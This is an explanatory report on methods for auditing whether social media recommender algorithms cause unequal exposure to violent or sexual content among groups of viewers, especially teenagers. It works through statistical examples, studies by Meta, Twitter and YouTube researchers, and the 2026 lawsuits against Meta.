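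For instance, an auditor might know how many viewers in each of two districts are heavily exposed to violence, but not which ones. Each district has 100 viewers. Group A makes up 70 percent of the first district and 30 percent of the second, and group B makes up the rest. Twenty viewers are heavily exposed in the first district and 10 in the second. All 30 could belong to A, or all 30 could belong to B. Since each group has 100 members in total, the rate of heavy exposure could be 30 percentage points higher in A, 30 points higher in B, or anything in between. The weighted method would estimate that the rate is 4 points higher in A, without showing how little the data support that estimate.

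If A made up 98 percent of the first district and 2 percent of the second, at least 18 and at most 22 of the 30 would belong to A. The auditor could then report that A's rate was between 6 and 14 points higher, which is less precise than a single figure but enough to establish that A is more exposed.

To get a single figure, an auditor needs to know either the viewers' real groups or the size of the errors in the group labels. Privacy technology can help with both. A survey organisation could hold viewers' answers about their race while the platform holds records of what it showed them, and a cryptographic calculation could combine the two and release only group totals. Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that lenders had no secure way to do this.

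Randomised response, an older technique from survey research, adds errors on purpose. For example, each viewer's phone could report the correct group with a probability of 75 percent and the other group otherwise. If A and B are the same size, watch the same amount and have true rates of 6 and 2 percent, the reported groups would have these rates:

reported A: 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 2% = 5%

reported B: 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% = 3%

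The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, and the auditor can double it to recover the true gap. This works because the phone's errors occur at a known rate and don't depend on what the viewer watched, unlike errors in groups inferred from surnames or viewing habits. However, she would need more viewers for the same precision. Neither method helps with people who refuse to answer or with a 13-year-old who gives everyone the same false age.

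## Separating the algorithm's effect from viewers' choices

An exposure gap between groups of viewers does not show that the recommender caused it, even if the auditor labels every video correctly and knows every viewer's age and sex. The groups differ in whom they follow, what they search for and which videos they linger on, and the recommender responds to all of this.

Suppose a recommender has a single rule. Violent videos make up 10 percent of the feed for anyone who watched a fight to the end in the past week, and 1 percent for everyone else. If half of the boys and a fifth of the girls watched a fight, and everyone gets the same number of impressions, the exposure rates are:

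boys: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

girls: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The rule ignores viewers' sex, so the gap of 2.7 points would disappear if boys and girls watched the same things. It would also disappear if the recommender gave everyone the same share of violence. If the company lowered the 10 percent to 5 percent, the gap would fall to 1.2 points without any change in what people watched. It therefore makes little sense to ask how many of the 2.7 points are due to the software and how many to the viewers. An auditor can only estimate how the gap would change under a specified alternative.

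Viewers' choices also depend on earlier recommendations. A boy may have watched the fight only because it came up in his feed.

### Four baselines for the same feed

Suppose that 6 percent of the impressions in a 15-year-old boy's feed are violent. The table compares this rate with four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Violent share | Feed ÷ baseline | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of the accounts he follows | 8% | 0.75 | Suppression |
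| Non-personalised feed of popular videos | 3% | 2.0 | Promotion |
| All the videos available to him | 5% | 1.2 | Promotion |
| Matched account with the same history, registered as an adult | 9% | 0.67 | Suppression |

A critic could say that the platform doubles this boy's exposure to violence, the company could reply that it cuts his exposure by a quarter, and both could be right because they would be answering different questions.

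A chronological feed keeps the viewer's choice of accounts and removes the ranking. It suits networks built around following people, but an account that posts 50 clips a day can fill it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) also notes that Twitter's chronological timeline was open to a kind of spam that its engagement-based timeline resisted.

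Comparing the boy's feed with a non-personalised feed shows the effect of personalisation, although popularity still affects what the non-personalised feed contains. Comparing it with the catalogue shows whether violent videos are recommended more than their share of the catalogue, but the catalogue includes many videos that hardly anyone would watch. Comparing it with a matched account isolates the effect of one characteristic, in this case his registered age. An auditor should choose the baseline before seeing the results, or report several.

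### Meta's study of vulnerable teenagers

An internal Meta study that Reuters described in October 2025 found that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw about three times as much content close to eating-disorder material as other teenagers did. A broader set of provocative posts made up 27 percent of what they saw, compared with 13.6 percent for the others. According to the Deccan Chronicle, the content close to eating-disorder material included posts with "prominent display" of chests, buttocks or thighs. The study's examples also included fight videos and a close-up of a woman's lacerated neck. Instagram's rules allowed these posts.

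There are at least three explanations for the gap. Teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for such posts. They may instead have lingered on a few, which led the recommender to supply more. Or the posts may have made teenagers feel bad, in which case exposure put them in the vulnerable group. An audit that compares ages avoids this last problem because a feed can't change a viewer's age. Meta's researchers wrote that it was "not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings".

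Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searches. That makes deliberate searching a less likely explanation, but the feed also responds to whom teenagers follow and what they watch. Separate figures for followed accounts, searches and recommendations would have helped distinguish the algorithm's effect from teenagers' choices.

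Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He added that Meta had halved the age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025. This would reduce exposure, but if it fell by the same proportion in both groups, the ratio between the vulnerable teenagers' exposure and the others' would stay the same.

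The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools, which the company had designed to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5 percent of the sensitive content that it thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. If the tools caught 1.5 percent of this content in both groups and raised no false alarms, the 13.4-point gap would have appeared as 0.2 points. An outsider whose queries relied on the tools' labels would probably have missed the gap.

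### Evidence from the 2026 court cases

Meta's earlier research on teenagers had similar limits. The Wall Street Journal (2021) published extracts from internal presentations, including a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In notes added to one of the presentations, Facebook replied that the results reflected people's own perceptions and that the method could not test causal claims about social media and health. This is a fair point about surveys, although the company was able to run experiments.

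In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of designing its apps to hook children and hiding the risks. The Irish Times (2026), in *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, quotes documents that described young users as "the best ones" and teenagers as "hooked". These documents are evidence about compulsive use, but they don't show which teenagers saw more violent or sexual material.

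The states also revealed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, saw it. The lawyers wanted to reduce his "litigation exposure risk", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*, and Mosseri testified that he had not known this. An auditor who receives only a company's summaries has good reason to request the underlying figures.

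The states' trial against Meta was supposed to last through October, but Meta settled in less than ten days, so much of the planned evidence never came out in court. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the agreement covers claims by 47 states. In October, Meta settled with a teenager during a separate trial over depression and eating disorders, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Coverage of these cases does not seem to include any new comparison of what different groups of teenagers saw.

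The states' settlement with Meta could produce better evidence. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta must let teenagers switch to a chronological feed and must give an independent auditor access to raw data. The terms still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced them.

Simply comparing teenagers who switch with those who don't would be misleading, because those who switch may have been unhappy with their feeds or have stricter parents. A better method would be to show a prompt about the new option to a random half of teenagers. Suppose 30 percent of that half switch, compared with 10 percent of the others, and the average exposure rates are 4.6 and 5 percent. If the prompt affects exposure only by persuading people to switch, the effect on those it persuaded is:

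(4.6% − 5.0%) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −2 percentage points

The terms that Bansal and Hendrix describe don't require Meta to do this. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told them that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

### Twitter's randomised comparison

The most direct way to measure a recommender's effect is to randomly assign people to different feeds, so that the groups have similar interests at the start. Twitter did this in the study of political posts that the GPAI experts took as their model. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* and suggest using a similar method for hate speech and abusive content.

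"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" measured amplification by reach, the number of people who encountered at least one tweet from a chosen set. An amplification of 100 percent means that the set reached twice as large a share of people with the personalised feed as of people with the chronological feed. Canada's Conservatives had an amplification of 167 percent and its Liberals 43 percent, but individual politicians' amplification had no statistically significant link to their party. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party may reach many of the same people, who count only once towards the party's reach.

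Reach can hardly rise once nearly everyone has seen some sensitive content, so an auditor should use exposure rates instead. To find out how much the recommender adds to a gap between boys and girls, she would calculate:

added gap = [E(boys) − E(girls)] with the recommender − [E(boys) − E(girls)] with the chronological feed

Suppose boys' exposure rate is 6 percent with the recommender and 4 percent with the chronological feed, while girls' rates are 2 and 3 percent. The gap between boys and girls is 4 percentage points with the recommender and 1 point with the chronological feed. The recommender therefore widens the gap by 3 points, raising boys' exposure by 2 points and lowering girls' by 1.

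Even this experiment had flaws. People with the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the personalised feed and shared. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the difference between the groups, so their figures probably understate the recommender's effect. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the personalised feed kept changing. Because the experiment tested the whole recommender, it could not identify which signal produced the political differences. To find out, a company would have to change the weight of one signal at a time, such as watch time.

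Outsiders can run a smaller experiment without the platform's help. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) recorded the tweets that appeared in volunteers' browsers for a week, then randomly assigned each volunteer to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and used software to block the other. The same design could work on any platform with two feeds, including the large ones that European law requires to offer an option without profiling. However, detecting a gap in exposure to rare content would take many volunteers.

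Another option is to collect a chronological feed and an engagement-based feed for the same person. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* calculates an author's amplification by subtracting the number of the author's tweets in users' chronological timelines from the number in their engagement-based ones. Since each person is compared with themselves, differences in taste between people can't explain the result. However, both feeds start from the same list of followed accounts, which past recommendations may have influenced.

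### Accounts that copy real histories

Simulated accounts usually have invented habits, while records of real viewers do not show what would have happened if those viewers had behaved differently. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined simulated accounts with real viewing histories. They selected 125 histories from Nielsen's panel of American computer users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos.

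For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated:

preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

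On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

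Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender had, if anything, a moderating effect. But the real people had also used YouTube with its recommender and may have found some of their partisan videos through it, so what the researchers call "preference" includes some influence from earlier recommendations. The experiment shows what happens when someone stops choosing and follows the recommender, not what they would have watched if YouTube had no recommender.

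The accounts also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories did not include viewing on phones. Each video received its channel's score. This would be a serious weakness in an audit of violence, because a news channel may post coverage of a bombing and of a budget speech on the same day.

To study unequal exposure, an auditor could copy the histories of real boys and girls and run each history on accounts registered as male and as female. Suppose the exposure rates are:

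| Account registered as | Boys' histories | Girls' histories |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 6% | 3% |
| Female | 5% | 2% |

The rate is 4 points higher for boys' histories on male accounts than for girls' histories on female accounts. Three of those points come from the histories and one from the registered sex. As in the example of the fight videos, the company still partly causes the three-point difference, because it decides how strongly the recommender responds to a history.

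### Newer tests, and the gap in the research

No published study yet seems to use either of these designs to compare groups' exposure to violent or sexual content. The closest recent work tests how TikTok responds to an interest.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 simulated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Most were given an interest in a polarising topic, such as vaccination or US politics, with cooking as the neutral comparison. The accounts first searched for their topic and watched matching videos. A language model then selected which recommended videos each account would watch in full, like and bookmark. TikTok personalised the feed more strongly for cooking than for any polarising topic except US politics.

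The cooking comparison is useful because any interest can fill a feed. If an account that likes fight videos got a feed with 30 percent fights, and one that likes cooking videos got 50 percent cooking, the recommender would be responding less to the interest in fights, though the viewer would still see a lot of violence. Without the cooking account, an auditor might conclude from the 30 percent that TikTok favours violence. All of the accounts were registered as aged 18 to 24, so the audit can't show whether TikTok responds differently to younger teenagers.

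Le and colleagues built a program to steer TikTok's feed and tested it on negative mental health videos, which are closer to the sensitive content this report covers. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* tested five new Instagram teen accounts with the default protections on, and Instagram recommended sexual content to all five. To find out what caused these recommendations, the testers would need to compare matched accounts that differed in age or behaviour.

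Auditors can also test the ranking software directly. Pagan and colleagues experimented with language models, keeping the posts the same and changing the information the models received about them. Adding likes and follower counts generally made the selection of authors more unequal, while adding the authors' demographic details changed little. An auditor could do the same for viewers by keeping the candidate videos fixed and changing first the viewer's sex, then the viewing history. Pagan and colleagues' result also suggests that removing sex from a recommender's inputs may not remove a gap in exposure between boys and girls.

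### Why logs are seldom enough

Logs record which videos people watched after a recommendation, but not what they would have watched without it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates that recommenders generate 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity are probably too high because they count all such clicks as effects of the recommender.

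An auditor could compare boys and girls with the same viewing history. This would show whether the recommender treats similar viewers differently now, but it would miss any effect that earlier recommendations had on those histories.

Logs can be enough to separate the algorithm's effect from viewers' choices if they record an experiment or something close to one. The simplest case is a test in which the company randomly assigned viewers to different feeds. Comparing exposure just before and after viewers turn 18 can also help. If the rate is 3 percent in the month before their registered 18th birthday and 5 percent in the month after, a change in taste is unlikely to explain the increase, so the platform's age rules probably kept the earlier rate down. However, this comparison would not show how those rules affect 13-year-olds.

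The designs need very different kinds of access.

| Design | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform assigns feeds at random | Control over the live recommender, plus logs with viewers' groups | The company has to agree or be compelled |
| Outsiders assign volunteers at random | Volunteers, recording software and a choice of feeds | Small, self-selected samples |
| Accounts copy real histories | Viewing histories and many accounts | Artificial viewing, and the platform may close the accounts |
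| Ranking test with fixed videos | The ability to run the recommender on chosen inputs | Leaves out how videos become candidates |

Queries like those in the Dailymotion audit fit one of these rows only if the company loads the results of an experiment. The European rules on researchers' access don't let an auditor order a new experiment.

### Is the platform responsible?

Adults have a good claim to choose legal material for themselves. If men watch more horror trailers than women, a platform that equalized their exposure rates would have to withhold videos men want or show women videos they don't want. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that critics should pay more attention to the supply of and demand for problematic content, since people may find it elsewhere. They cite research showing that closing Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content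 its users consumed. But they say their results do not excuse platforms from reducing harm.

Exposure is harder to attribute to viewers' choices when the recommender responds to small actions. Searching for fight videos is a choice, but watching one for ten seconds may reflect shock or curiosity. Some viewers even want the opposite of what the recommender shows them. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, accounts that engaged with mental health videos were shown more harmful videos, but a teenager looking for help with self-harm has not asked for more videos about it.

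Choice is an even weaker defence when the viewer is a child. A cinema that lets a 13-year-old into an adults-only film can't excuse itself by saying that the child bought a ticket. Meta's lawyers argued in the Oakland trial that the company had been sensitive to the risks of overuse and tried to address them, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri conceded that fewer teenagers than he had hoped used a feature meant to help them manage their time. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relied too much on parents and did too little about default algorithms designed to keep children on the apps.

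American courts have become less willing to treat recommendations as merely other people's content. Le and colleagues describe a case over the deaths of children who had tried TikTok's "Blackout Challenge". In 2022, a district court held that TikTok was protected by Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. An appeals court overturned the decision in 2024 because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own expression. A Los Angeles jury later found Meta to blame in a case about young users' addiction to social media, and Meta appealed in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Neither case decided whether a platform is liable for a gap in exposure between groups.

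One can reasonably object to holding platforms responsible for every gap in exposure among minors. A 17-year-old who follows war reporters will see more violence than one who follows footballers, and may be better informed for it. A platform that had to eliminate this difference would probably hide the reporters' work. But it could respect a teenager's choice of whom to follow and still stop treating a few seconds of attention to a post as a request for more like it.

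Platforms should therefore be held responsible for how their recommenders respond to children, even when the children's behaviour helped to produce the gap. They control how strong that response is, while a 13-year-old usually doesn't know that it exists. For adults, the platform's responsibility depends much more on whether they searched for the material, followed its creators or merely paused on it. The remedy also depends on the cause, since giving less weight to watch time could narrow a gap caused by pausing but would do little about one caused by the accounts people follow.
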